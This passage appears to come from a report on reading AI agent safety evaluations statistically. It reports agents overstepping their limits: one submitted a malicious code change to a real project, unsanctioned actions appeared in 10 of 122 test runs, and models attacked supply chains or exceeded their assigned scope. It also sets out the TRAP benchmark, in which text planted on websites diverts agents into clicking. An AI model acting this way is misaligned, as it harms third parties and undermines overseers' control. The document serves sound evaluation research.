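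The harness seems to affect safety scores less than ability scores. Starace cites Gringras (2026), which used 62,808 observations of six models in four configurations and found only small effects on measured safety when the evaluation format was held constant. A shared harness is therefore more acceptable for measuring refusals than for measuring the most a model can do.

### Agents that follow planted text

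TRAP, a benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, measures how often hostile text planted on a website diverts an agent from its task. It combines 18 harmless tasks on copies of six popular websites with 35 templates for the planted text, for 630 trials per model. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted link or button. An agent is less likely to fail at this single step through incompetence than at a long harmful task, and a program can record the click without a judging model.

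| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no attack | Trials in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

These rates are out of date because the models are from 2025, but they illustrate the problem. Judged on attacks alone, Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the second-safest model, but it completed only four of the 18 harmless tasks (22%). GPT-5, the only model that did better than Maverick on attacks by more than the margin of error, completed 16. A buyer would have good reason to call GPT-5 robust, but little reason to say the same of Maverick.

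Dividing one column by the other would be a mistake here, because completing a task takes many steps and falling for an attack takes one click. A better report would sort the attacked trials into those in which the agent finished its task and ignored the planted text, those in which it clicked, and those in which it did neither. The last group can be large. In 639 of the 3,780 trials, the agent encountered the planted text and then ran out of steps. Unless they also clicked, these agents count as having resisted in the attack success rate.

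The average rate of 25% also depends on which attacks were used. Small changes to the planted material or its context often doubled the success rate, so a different set of templates could give a very different figure for the same models.

In TRAP, Korgul and colleagues gave agents screenshots, accessibility trees and page code, separately and in combination, and saw very small differences in both success on harmless tasks and attack success. They then used only the accessibility tree for the main results. All the attacks were text, so this comparison doesn't show how agents respond to hostile images.

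A finding of no difference is only as strong as the number of trials behind it. Each TRAP website has 105 combinations of task and template. Suppose an evaluator runs them once with text alone and once with text plus screenshots, and the true attack rate with text alone is 25%. Treating the two sets as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/105) = 6.0 points

and the 95% interval extends nearly 12 points either way. If screenshots raised the attack rate from 25% to 35%, the test would find a statistically significant difference only about 36% of the time. The true increase would have to be about 18 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. "No significant difference" between two sets of 105 trials is therefore compatible with a change that a company would very much want to know about. With all 630 combinations in each condition, the test would detect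 the 10-point increase about 97% of the time. Comparing the same combinations in pairs could make either test more sensitive.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Agents can also do harm without instructions from the user or a hostile page. In 2026, during routine cyber testing, AISI discovered that an agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project. The institute stopped the tests, reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert analysis, and identified 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 10 of them.

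Of the 122 runs, 10 had at least one case, a rate of 8% with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. Dividing the 19 cases by 122 would give nearly 16%, but that counts some runs more than once. Neither figure applies to ordinary office work, because these agents were taking a hacking test. The runs also came from several models, including 43 from Mythos 5 and 35 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so 8% isn't the rate for any single model.

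Different tests can give opposite results on whether a new model is riskier than earlier ones. In September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0.0%.

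Both organisations may be right, because the scenarios give an agent different reasons and opportunities to overstep, as with cheating rates. Competence may also explain part of AISI's result, since a weak model can't complete a supply-chain attack even if it tries. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help separate the two explanations, as would measuring how well each model performs the same steps when it has permission.

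An evaluation that finds a rate of zero should also report the number of runs. If an agent never oversteps in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. After 100 clean runs, that limit is 3%, so a company that gives the agent 10,000 similar tasks a day could see up to 300 violations daily. Lowering the limit to one violation a day would take about 30,000 clean runs.
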